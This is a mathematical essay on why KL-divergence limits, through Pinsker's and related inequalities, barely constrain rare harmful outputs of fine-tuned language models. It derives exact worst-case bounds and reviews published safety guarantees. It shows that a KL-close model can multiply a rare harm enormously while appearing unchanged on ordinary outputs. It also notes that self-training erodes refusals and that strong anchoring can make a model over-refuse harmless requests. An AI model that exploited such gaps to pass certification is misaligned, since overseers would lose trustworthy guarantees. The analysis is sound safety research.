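# Why Pinsker's inequality says almost nothing about rare harmful events when a model is held close to a reference by KL divergence

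## What does a KL limit promise, and why are rare events the hard case?

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. When developers fine-tune a trained model on a new task, or update one that people already use, they change these probabilities, and they want the change to be small for most behaviour. They often keep the altered model close to an earlier one that they trust, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A limit on KL divergence also limits how far the probability of any behaviour can move. Pinsker's inequality is the best-known result of this kind, and the guarantee it gives can be useful for common behaviour but is nearly useless for very rare behaviour.

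The reference model, Q, is the trusted model and stays fixed. The new model, P, is the altered one. A harmful event, A, is a set of responses, such as all those that contain a working recipe for a poison. On a fixed prompt or mix of prompts, the reference model produces a response in A with probability q, and the new model does so with probability p. The question is how large p can become when q is tiny and P stays close to Q.

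### Why developers keep a model near a reference

The practice comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that scored well. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts human ratings and makes mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument that a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit those mistakes. Developers also want to preserve the reference model's abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it already writes fluently, follows instructions and can tell which responses are reasonable. But according to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the KL term that helps prevent incoherent output also restricts how far the model can move, and so how much it can improve.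 Some developers now leave the term out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

Developers who update a model already in service have a different reason to want a KL limit. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main drawback of such updates as "loss of certification". Benchmark reports, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and integration tests apply to one exact version of the model, so developers must redo them for the next. It would be convenient if a small KL divergence between versions meant that the old results still held, at least approximately. The paper makes no such claim for its own method, which restricts the movement of the model's weights.

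Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the reference model "remain very unlikely" under a KL limit. (Their main concern is reference models that only imitate the people one trusts.) *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) gives a formal version. If each response is scored between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, the average score can change by no more than the total variation distance between the models, which is small when the KL divergence is small. This bound is correct, but whether it supports the informal claim depends on how low a probability must be to count as "very unlikely".

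### KL divergence and total variation distance

For any response y, the likelihood ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the new model's probability of y divided by the reference model's. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the new model produces:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)], summed over all responses y.

K is the KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. It is infinite if the new model can produce something that has zero probability under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage of KL, because any finite limit prevents the new model from producing outcomes that are impossible under the reference model. However, language models ordinarily give every possible next word at least a little probability, so a harmful response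 is rare but hardly ever impossible.

Take a case with two outcomes, harmful and harmless. The reference model gives the harmful one 10% and the new model gives it 20%. Then

K = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044 nats, after rounding.

Swapping the two models gives a KL divergence of 0.037, so the order matters. Here K means KL(P‖Q) unless stated otherwise, but some work on continual updating measures the divergence from the old model to the new one. *SafeAnchor* (2026) does so because that direction penalises a new model for giving low probability to responses the old model was likely to give, such as refusals. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) uses the same direction.

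The two-outcome example also applies to real models, which have vastly more possible responses. Sorting responses into classes can lower the KL divergence between two models but never raise it, a standard fact that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states formally. The two-outcome figure is therefore the minimum KL divergence needed to change a behaviour's probability from q to p. If K for whole responses is at most 0.01 nats, a behaviour's probability cannot have risen from 10% to 20%, whatever else changed.

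Total variation distance, a simpler measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. In the example it is 0.1. A limit on this distance directly bounds p, because p can exceed q by no more than the distance. Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on KL into a limit on total variation, and 0.01 nats becomes about 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

Limiting total variation directly is a poor alternative, because total variation ignores where the probability goes. Moving one percentage point onto a response that the reference model almost never gives counts as much as moving it onto a common one. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. KL divergence does penalise shifts towards unlikely responses more heavily, but converting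 a KL limit into a total variation bound loses much of that advantage.

One more fact about KL is necessary. A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and KL adds up along the way. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token KL divergences:

KL(P‖Q) = E[ Σₜ KL(P(· | y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) ‖ Q(· | y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)) ].

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the tokens so far, and the expectation is over responses from the new model. The proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and each term depends only on the tokens up to that point.

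Small per-token figures can thus add up to a sizeable total. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) describe a safety-training run in which the logged average KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token and responses were 750 to 800 tokens long. They advise against taking the log at face value, but doing so would allow nearly 1.5 nats per response.

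### Limits and penalties

Developers use phrases such as "KL constraint" for two rather different arrangements. A hard limit fixes a budget, and K may not exceed it. A penalty subtracts a multiple of K from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − β × K,

the objective that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) sets out. The number β is a price on movement away from the reference model. A price is not a ceiling: training can accept as much divergence as the extra reward will pay for. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a gain in reward could justify up to 10 nats. The price also applies to improvements. When the reference model has some chance of bad outputs, so does the model that maximises the penalised objective, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that pushing the chance lower means accepting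 a lower score on that objective.

Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher, with a constant KL penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty no longer had any effect. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never learned anything. So they built an architecture in which total KL for a whole conversation could not exceed a chosen budget of 10 or 20 nats.

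A KL limit can also be applied after training. Ariq and Shahid train a candidate model, then compare it with the old one on stored test cases that training did not use. Their procedure tries blends of the old and new weights. Among the blends that keep KL within the limit on every test case, it accepts the one closest to the candidate. If no blend qualifies, it rejects the update.

Some methods fall in between. Developers often adjust β during training to hold K near a target. In *HERD* (2026), the penalty weight grows while the model is over budget and decays to zero while it is within budget, and an audit then checks the final model against the original budget. A guarantee requires an established upper bound on K. A penalty coefficient alone does not supply one, so the developer has to measure K after training.

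### Why one in a billion

OpenAI's models reach more than one billion active users, according to OpenAI's *building abundant intelligence*, a company statement from July 2026. Daily message counts are harder to come by, but UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, gives about 2.5 billion a day for ChatGPT in mid-2025. A billion responses a day is therefore a modest round number for a large service. If q is one in a billion, the reference model produces the harmful event about once a day. If p is 7%, the new model produces it 70 million times a day. Pinsker's inequality with a limit of 0.01 nats cannot exclude the second figure. (The true maximum is lower than 7%, though still very far above one in a billion.)

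Rare events cause this trouble because KL is an average over what the new model actually does. An event that remains rare contributes little to the average, even if it has become far more frequent than it was. The two-outcome formula gives the least KL that various changes require:

| Change in the event's probability | Least KL needed (nats) | Extra events a day, at a billion responses |
|---|---|---|
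| 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 100 million |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 10 million |
| 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion | 0.0000000004 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in a million | 0.000006 | about 1,000 |

A limit of 0.01 nats rules out doubling the probability of a behaviour that starts at 10%. The thousandfold increase in the last row uses less than a thousandth of that limit. The logarithm of its likelihood ratio is large, at 6.9, but KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, and this one has a weight of only one in a million.

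Engineers also use the figure of one in a billion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft in the United States, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) asks that catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". This means an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA treats the figure as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement, and it does not normally accept a single failure as extremely improbable. Its categories step down by factors of a hundred, and for the rarest one a factor of three can still count as "on the order of", so tolerances for rare disasters are ratios. An allowance of 7 percentage points would let a one-in-a-billion probability rise through every category on the FAA's scale and end up above the most frequent one.

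The comparison is imperfect because a response is not an hour of flight. There is also no reason to think that current models meet such a standard for harmful output in general. On one set of prompts that test for unsafe answers, Latif and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the nine models they compared, at 2.5%. One in a billion makes more sense as a target for the worst outcomes in ordinary use. Testing alone can hardly confirm that a model meets this target, because a developer would need about three billion independent responses with no harmful ones to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. This difficulty makes a mathematical guarantee attractive.

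### Two ways for a bound to be vacuous

A bound is vacuous when it excludes nothing, as when an upper bound on a probability is 1 or more. At 10 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.2 on the shift in a probability, so it restricts nothing. Ariq and Shahid warn that their own bound for a system acting over many steps "can still be vacuous". With the limit of 0.05 nats per step from their experiment, and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the change in average reward per step reaches 1 after 40 steps.

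A true bound can be well below 1 and still far above any tolerable rate. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time in a test by Latif and colleagues. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it and establishes that K for whole responses, on those same prompts, is at most 0.01 nats. The new unsafe rate must then lie between 8.4% and 22.5%, which is useful to know. (The prompts must be the same because, as Latif and colleagues point out, KL values logged under a safety prompt do not bound the unsafe rate in plain chat.) If the same limit is applied to a harm with a rate of one in a billion, the new rate must lie between zero and 7%. The margin is still about 7 percentage points, but a developer who needs the harm to stay near one in a billion has learned almost nothing. This is the main sense in which Pinsker's inequality is vacuous for rare events.

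## How do Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber let a one-in-a-billion event reach several percent?

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two models is at most √(K/2), so

p ≤ q + √(K/2).

At 0.01 nats, the added term is √0.005, or 7.1%, whatever q is. When the reference model's probability q is 40%, q makes up most of the bound, but when q is one in a billion, the added term makes up practically all of it.

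Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published another inequality of this form in 1978:

p ≤ q + √(1 − e^(−K)).

At 0.01 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound adds 10.0%. For small K its added term is larger than Pinsker's, by a factor of up to √2, but for large K it is smaller. Pinsker's term reaches 1 at 2 nats and keeps growing, so from there on the inequality cannot rule out that the two models have no responses in common. The Bretagnolle–Huber term stays below 1 for any finite K. Canonne's *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (2022) argues that this makes it the more useful of the two.

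This matters when statisticians work out how much data a test needs. In Canonne's example, telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one takes more and more tosses as the tolerable chance of error shrinks. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality proves this, while Pinsker's gives a minimum number of tosses that stops growing. But this advantage doesn't help with rare harm under a small KL limit. At 0.01 nats, Bretagnolle–Huber allows a shift of 10 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for Pinsker's. A looser version in a textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov, which limits the shift to 1 − ½e^(−K), allows more than 50.

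### Where the proof of Pinsker's inequality loses rare events

Pinsker proved a weaker form of the inequality, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the best constant. Canonne's short proof shows exactly where the inequality stops being useful for rare events.

It starts by sorting all responses into two classes, harmful and harmless. Sorting cannot raise the KL divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K.

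This step drops two terms, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) write out in *THINKSAFE*, a paper on safety training for reasoning models. They are the divergence between the two models within the harmful class and the divergence within the harmless class, each weighted by the new model's probability for that class. Both terms are zero if the new model changes only the total probability of each class and keeps the proportions within each class the same. The step can therefore be exact for rare events as well as common ones.

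The next step rewrites the left-hand side as an integral:

∫ (p − x) / [x(1 − x)] dx, for x from q to p.

Differentiating p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x) with respect to x confirms this. Nothing has been lost yet.

The last step uses the fact that x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, which it reaches at x = 1/2. Dividing by 1/4 instead of by x(1 − x) can only make the integral smaller, so

K ≥ 4 ∫ (p − x) dx = 2(p − q)².

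Rearranging gives |p − q| ≤ √(K/2). Since the argument works for any event, it also bounds the total variation distance.

The bound is loose for rare events because the proof replaces x(1 − x) with 1/4, and so uses a factor of 4 throughout. The true factor, 1/[x(1 − x)], is 4 at x = 50%, about 11 at 10%, 101 at 1% and a billion at one in a billion. The replacement loses almost nothing when q and p are both near one half, but it leaves out most of the KL that the change requires when the integral starts near zero.

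Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of up to 7.07 percentage points at 0.01 nats. The table uses the two-outcome formula to show the KL that a rise of this size actually requires from different starting probabilities.

| Reference probability q | KL needed to add 7.07 points (nats) | Multiple of the 0.01 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01003 | 1.003 |
| 10% | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 24 |
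| 1 in a million | 0.72 | 72 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.21 | 121 |

If the KL divergence is at most 0.01 nats, an event that starts at one in a billion stays below 0.1%, well under the 7% that Pinsker's inequality allows. The inequality is correct, but it overstates the danger because it applies the same bound to every event, including rare ones, as to an event with a probability of one half.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality has a different proof, which uses only the total overlap between the two models. The smaller of the two models' probabilities for each response, summed over all responses, gives 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance. The larger ones sum to 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums is at least the square of Σ √(P(y)Q(y)). By Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms), that square is at least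 e^(−K). So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−K), which gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)). A one-in-a-billion event contributes a negligible amount to the overlap, so the proof does not use its low probability.

### Why no function of K alone does better

There is almost no room for a sharper inequality that still needs only K. By the two-outcome formula, a new model within 0.01 nats of the reference can raise an event's probability from q = 50% to 57.06%. Any valid inequality of the form p ≤ q + g(K) must cover this case, so g(0.01) must be at least 7.06%. Because g does not depend on q, the upper bound on the one-in-a-billion event's probability is also at least 7.06%.

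Canonne uses a fair coin and a slightly biased one to prove that nobody can improve the constant in Pinsker's inequality. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker’s Bound*, derives the best possible g, which is the largest gap p − q that any pair of models can have within a given KL, and shows that two outcomes are enough to find it. At 0.01 nats, the worst case is an event that rises from 47.6% to 54.7%. The best possible added term is then 7.067 percentage points, against Pinsker's 7.071, so no choice of g can improve on Pinsker by more than 0.004 percentage points at this KL.

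Igor Vajda asked for the best version of Pinsker's inequality around 1970, and Fedotov and colleagues later described the answer as a curve in terms of an auxiliary variable. Reid and Williamson gave the first explicit formula in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009). The table compares all three bounds.

| KL limit (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible from K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
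| 0.001 | 2.24% | 3.16% | 2.24% |
| 0.01 | 7.07% | 9.98% | 7.07% |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 30.8% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 93.0% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 224% | 99.998% | 99.995% |

Each figure is the largest increase in an event's probability that the bound allows. The best bound is noticeably tighter than Pinsker's only from about 1 nat upwards, where all three bounds allow increases of more than 60 percentage points. A useful bound for rare events has to depend on q.

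### Working backwards from a tolerable rate

A developer may prefer to start from the rate that they can accept and ask how small K must be. Suppose that q is one in a billion and that the new model must stay below one in 100 million, a tenfold rise. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only if √(K/2) is at most 9 × 10⁻⁹, which means

K ≤ 2 × (9 × 10⁻⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats.

Bretagnolle–Huber requires a limit on K half as large as Pinsker's. The two-outcome formula shows that a tenfold rise takes at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats, so Pinsker's limit is about 87 million times stricter than necessary. Pinsker's limit scales with the square of the tolerable rate, so every tenfold reduction in that rate requires a hundredfold reduction in K. Using Pinsker to keep the event below 1% requires a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats, which is strict but imaginable, and keeping it below one in a million requires 2 × 10⁻¹².

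No developer could meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁶ nats with a model that had learned anything, because the log-probability of a typical response could change by only about 0.00000002. Rounding errors in ordinary computation can be larger than that. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same four models twice, with the same recorded settings and with each model always choosing its most probable next token. In each set of responses, at most one in 100 were identical the second time. They think the computer added numbers in a different order, and the rounding errors occasionally changed a token. Errors of that size could put two runs of the same model further apart than the limit allows.

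### Published guarantees of this kind

Researchers were using Pinsker's inequality for safety guarantees well before anyone fine-tuned chatbots. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted an agent to earn more reward with each training step while some expected cost stayed below a limit d. Their motivating example is a factory robot that could damage itself or hurt people nearby. The agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and every update has to keep the average KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one below a limit δ. With Pinsker's inequality they prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

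d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any situation.

With the plausible values γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 1,400 × ε. If each time step costs at most 1, the weighted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee is vacuous unless ε is below about 0.07. If the cost is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, the added term does not shrink as d shrinks. It is small if ε is small, which means that the new policy does nothing notably dangerous in any situation. A single situation in which it does is enough to make ε large.

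Achiam and colleagues knew their theory was conservative. They derived an update that provably keeps the cost within the limit, but set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice. The approximation they used instead kept simulated robots within their cost limits while the robots learned to move. Later work has kept the same design, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes the KL limit as the way to keep each step small enough for stable learning.

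Language-model papers now use the same two inequalities, Pinsker's for each prompt and Jensen's to average over prompts. *NeuronGuard* (2026) compares a model with an ablated copy, which has some parts disabled. If the KL divergence between them averages at most η over a set of unsafe prompts, their total variation distance averages at most √(η/2).

#### Anchoring a safety circuit

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, study models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves. This training rewards only performance on the task, and the models gradually refuse fewer harmful requests. Liu and his co-authors look inside each model for a "safety circuit", a set of fewer than 2% of its internal features that has a strong effect on refusals. They then penalise any change in how active those features are. The penalty is a KL divergence, but it compares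 the circuit's activity before and after training and not the models' outputs. (It also runs in the reverse direction, from the reference model to the new one.)

Their theorem says that if this divergence is at most ε, the average refusal probability on harmful prompts changes by at most C√ε. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. The constant is

C = L × B × √N / √2,

where N is the number of features in the circuit, B is the largest activity that any feature can have, and L measures how sharply the refusal probability responds to the circuit. The paper gives no value for L, so the theorem never yields a number. It could easily be vacuous. With a circuit of 1,000 features, and L and B both equal to 1, C would be about 22, and the bound would pass 1 as soon as ε exceeded 0.002.

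Refusals probably do not depend on the circuit alone. When the researchers switched it off completely in a Llama model, the refusal rate was still 48.7%, down from 96.2%. Under the more generous assumption that refusals depend only on the circuit, and in the same way before and after training, Pinsker's inequality would give √(ε/2) directly, without C. An ε of 0.01 would then allow a change of 7.1 percentage points.

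The measurements are far more impressive than the theorem. The table shows how often three models refused harmful requests from a set of 520 that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. The training lasted 500 steps and was one of the two kinds they tested.

| Model | Before training | After, without the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

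With the anchor, all three stayed above 95%. In a much longer run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model finished at 95.8% with the anchor and 61.2% without it. However, at the penalty strength the researchers recommend, a model might refuse nearly 18% of harmless requests. These results are good evidence that the method preserves refusals on prompts like those in the test. They provide little evidence about rare harm, because 520 prompts cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, and neither can the theorem.

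#### What ThinkSafe claims

Lee and colleagues are more careful about what their bounds mean. Their method, ThinkSafe, has a reasoning model generate its own safety training data. They put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, collect the model's responses and discard any that a separate safety classifier judges unsafe. They do the same for harmless prompts, without the instruction, and then fine-tune the model on the remaining responses.

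They apply Pinsker's inequality only to the harmless prompts, where the worry is that safety training might make the model less capable. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct. The average score can change by no more than

(share of responses that the classifier rejects) + √(δ/2),

where δ is the average KL divergence from the filtered responses to the fine-tuned model. For Qwen3-8B the classifier rejected 0.74% of responses to harmless prompts. If δ were 0.01, average accuracy could change by up to 7.8 percentage points.

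A different bound is used for unsafe responses. The probability that the fine-tuned model produces a response the classifier would reject is at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 1.0% when δ is 0.01. This is about seven times tighter than Pinsker's 7.1% because the filtered responses contain no rejected ones. Guaranteeing a probability of at most one in a billion would still require a δ of about one in a billion.

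The appendix ends by listing what the analysis leaves open. The inequalities hold when δ is large, but "may then be uninformative". Lee and colleagues do not show that fine-tuning on a limited amount of data makes δ small, or that the results carry over to other kinds of prompt. The bound on unsafe responses also covers only those the classifier labels unsafe. None of this is a problem for their purpose. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, ThinkSafe cut the rate of harmful responses from Qwen3-4B from 38.2% to 9.6%, and at rates like these a few percentage points either way do not change the conclusion.

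#### A distance bound that is no certificate

Latif and colleagues use a training method that pulls the model's weights back towards their starting values, and they show that this can limit how far the unsafe rate moves. The limit is the distance the weights move multiplied by a constant for how sensitive the unsafe rate is to the weights. They did not estimate the constant, and they warn that it can be large. If the model always picks its most probable token, a tiny change in the weights can change the response, and the bound may not hold at all.

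They add that the bound limits improvement as much as deterioration, so they call it a statement about staying close to the starting model and "not a safety certificate".

The same is true of Pinsker's inequality. Their method, for example, reduced VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%. By Pinsker's inequality, a change of 5.5 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at least 0.006 nats, and the two-outcome formula raises that minimum to 0.013. A limit of 0.005 nats for whole responses on those same prompts would have ruled out this improvement, because it would have kept the new model too close to the less safe original.

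### Where an additive bound is the right tool

Pinsker's inequality is a reasonable choice for most of these papers because they are about common events. If a model refuses 97% of harmful requests and K on those requests is at most 0.01 nats, the inequality guarantees that the new model refuses at least 89.9%. The exact minimum is about 94.3%, so the bound is loose by a few percentage points, but people already measure refusal rates in percentage points. Lowering the limit on K to 0.001 nats raises the guarantee to 94.8%. Developers can compare these figures directly with benchmark results and use them to decide whether an update needs a full round of new tests.

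Additive bounds also have the practical advantage that a developer can use them without knowing the reference rate q. One value of K gives a bound for every event, including kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to test for. More refined bounds require a separate estimate of q for each behaviour, and that estimate may be impossible to get for very rare behaviour.

The weakness of Pinsker's inequality is visible even at a 97% refusal rate if one looks at the failures instead of the refusals. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the reference model answers 30, and the inequality allows the new model to answer up to 101. If the answers are only mildly objectionable, it may be sensible to describe this as 71 more responses per 1,000. But most people would look at the ratio, and see that the number had more than tripled, if the answers were instructions that could get someone killed.

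Pinsker's inequality rules out a doubling of an event's probability only if q, its probability under the reference model, is greater than √(K/2). When K is 0.01 nats, q must be above 7.1%. To rule out a doubling from one in a billion, K would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats.

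## What is the highest probability the event can actually reach?

The proof of Pinsker's inequality loses rare events only in its last step, which treats every probability as if it were near one half. Stopping before that step leaves the two-outcome inequality:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K.

The left-hand side is zero when p equals q and grows as p rises above q, so for any K and q there is a largest p that satisfies the inequality. That p is the exact bound, which is 0.079% for a one-in-a-billion event and a limit of 0.01 nats.

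In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) show that the inequality also holds for scores between 0 and 1, with the two models' average scores in place of p and q. To prove this, they turn the score into an event by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each response and counting the response as harmful if the number is no greater than its score. The probability of this event is the average score, and the random number adds nothing to the KL divergence. A developer can therefore use the inequality when a grader rates harm on a scale. The inequality is exact for a yes-or-no event but may be loose for graded scores. For example, if all responses had the same score, no change of model could move the average.

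### A model that reaches the bound

To see that the bound is exact, take the largest p that the inequality allows and build a new model from the reference model. Multiply the probability of every harmful response by p/q, and the probability of every harmless response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The harmful responses now have a total probability of p and the harmless ones 1 − p, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The likelihood ratio takes only two values, and its average logarithm under the new model is

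p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is the left-hand side of the inequality. The new model uses exactly the KL that the limit allows, and its probability of harm is exactly p. No argument from K and q alone can give a lower bound, because this model would be a counterexample. A better guarantee needs some further fact about the new model, such as how the developer trained it.

With q at one in a billion and K at 0.01 nats, every harmful response becomes about 795,000 times more likely. The harmful responses contribute 0.0108 nats to the KL divergence and the harmless ones −0.0008. Each harmless response becomes only 0.08% less likely, and their relative proportions do not change. A developer who compared the two models on ordinary responses would find them practically identical.

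This is also the only model that reaches the bound, because changing the proportions within either class would increase the KL divergence without making harm more likely.

Statisticians who work on insurance and natural disasters have studied the same problem. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies how likely a loss above some level could be under any model close to a reference model. For KL and a wide class of similar divergences, the paper proves that the likelihood ratio between the worst model and the reference is one constant above the level and another below it.

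### What the bound allows

No formula in elementary functions gives p from K and q, but a computer can find p by repeatedly halving an interval. A probability of 50% would require 9.67 nats, so under a limit of 0.01 nats p must be lower. The computer then tries 25%, and so on. Twenty halvings locate p to within about 0.0001 percentage points. In the textbook *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2026) recommends this kind of search for a closely related problem, in which p is known and q is not.

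The table gives the highest probability that an event can reach from three starting points.

| KL limit (nats) | From 1% | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.48% | 0.023% | 0.0096% |
| 0.01 | 2.70% | 0.157% | 0.079% |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 1.19% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 76.3% | 51.6% |

At 0.01 nats, the exact bound for the one-in-a-billion event is 89 times lower than Pinsker's 7.1%. Seldin also gives a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that partly accounts for rarity, but it allows 2%, which is 25 times the exact bound. Even under the exact bound, a service with a billion responses a day could go from one harmful response a day to as many as 795,000, so the bound is of no use for a harm that has to stay near one in a billion.

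Making the event rarer under the reference lowers the maximum surprisingly little. The reference probabilities in the last two columns differ by a factor of a thousand, but at 0.01 nats the maximums differ only by a factor of two. Raising the event's probability from q to p requires a KL divergence of roughly p × ln(p/q) nats, and dividing q by a thousand adds only 6.9 to the logarithm.

The event can become certain once K reaches ln(1/q), or 20.7 nats for one in a billion. Lee and colleagues prove the general result while studying filters that accept only safe responses. Among all models that produce only responses from a given set, the closest to the original is the original restricted to that set, with a KL divergence of −ln(the original probability of the set). By the same result, removing the harmful event completely requires a KL divergence of −ln(1 − q), about a billionth of a nat.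 So a KL limit hardly restricts a developer who wants to eliminate a very rare harm, but it also doesn't prevent an enormous relative increase in the harm's probability.

An event with a probability of one in a billion per conversation under the reference model could reach 52% with a budget of 10 nats and 97% with a budget of 20 nats, the two conversation-wide budgets that Cohen and colleagues used.

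#### Many harms at once

The bound covers each event separately, but different harms have to share the same KL. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of harm, each with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and no response belongs to two kinds. Together they make a single event with a probability of one in a million. At 0.01 nats, the probability of this combined event can reach at most 0.157%, which is only about twice the maximum for one kind of harm alone. Adding up the thousand separate bounds would give 79%.

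Sharing does not stop one new model from raising many rare events together. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, consider questions such as how strong a wind New York should expect once in 1,000 years. They look at ever more extreme levels, which the reference model gives ever smaller probabilities q. However small the KL limit, they prove, some single model within it gives all sufficiently extreme levels a probability of at least

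c / (ln q)²,

where c is a constant. Going from one in a billion to one in a billion billion divides this minimum by only four. The worst-case average loss in a disaster may then be infinite, and they call such analyses "neither useful nor interesting".

#### The other direction of KL

The exact bound is different for developers who measure KL from the old model to the new one, as SafeAnchor and Ariq and Shahid do. The inequality becomes

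q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

When q is tiny, the first term is almost zero and the largest p is close to 1 − e^(−K). A limit of 0.01 nats then lets the one-in-a-billion event reach 1.0%, more than 12 times the maximum in the usual direction. Ariq and Shahid's limit of 0.05 nats would allow 4.9%, compared with 0.36% in the usual direction. Rarity gives practically no protection here because the divergence is averaged over the old model's responses, which almost never include the event.

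### A formula for small probabilities

For rare events, a simpler inequality gives almost the same answer and can be solved for p. It uses the fact that ln x is at least 1 − 1/x for any positive x. Applied to the harmless responses, this gives

(1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≥ q − p,

and substituting it into the two-outcome inequality gives

K ≥ p ln(p/q) − p + q.

This holds for every p, not only small ones, so solving it can overstate the maximum but never understate it. In terms of the multiple s = p/q by which the event's probability has risen, the right-hand side is q × φ(s), where

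φ(s) = s ln s − s + 1.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), which deals with worst cases over sets of models, uses the same function to define KL divergence as the average of φ(likelihood ratio) over the reference model's responses. No term in this average is negative, and the harmful event contributes q × φ(s) in the worst-case model. Birghila and colleagues derive the equation q × φ(s) = K differently, as the limiting form of the worst case when q approaches zero.

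Solving for p requires the Lambert W function. W(x) is the number t for which t × e^t = x, so it undoes multiplication of a number by its own exponential. (For positive x there is only one such t.) Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and dividing by q gives

s(ln s − 1) = (K − q)/q.

Write t for ln s − 1, so that s = e × e^t. The equation becomes

t × e^t = (K − q)/(eq),

which means that t = W((K − q)/(eq)). Since p = qs and st = (K − q)/q, the solution is

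p ≈ (K − q) / W((K − q)/(eq)).

For q = 10⁻⁹ and K = 0.01, the argument of W is about 3.68 million and W is 12.59. Dividing K by W gives 0.0795%, which exceeds the exact maximum by a relative 0.003%. The formula stays close even for much larger K. At K = 1 nat it gives 5.92%, where the exact maximum is 5.91%, and at 10 nats it gives 52.4%, where the exact maximum is 51.6%.

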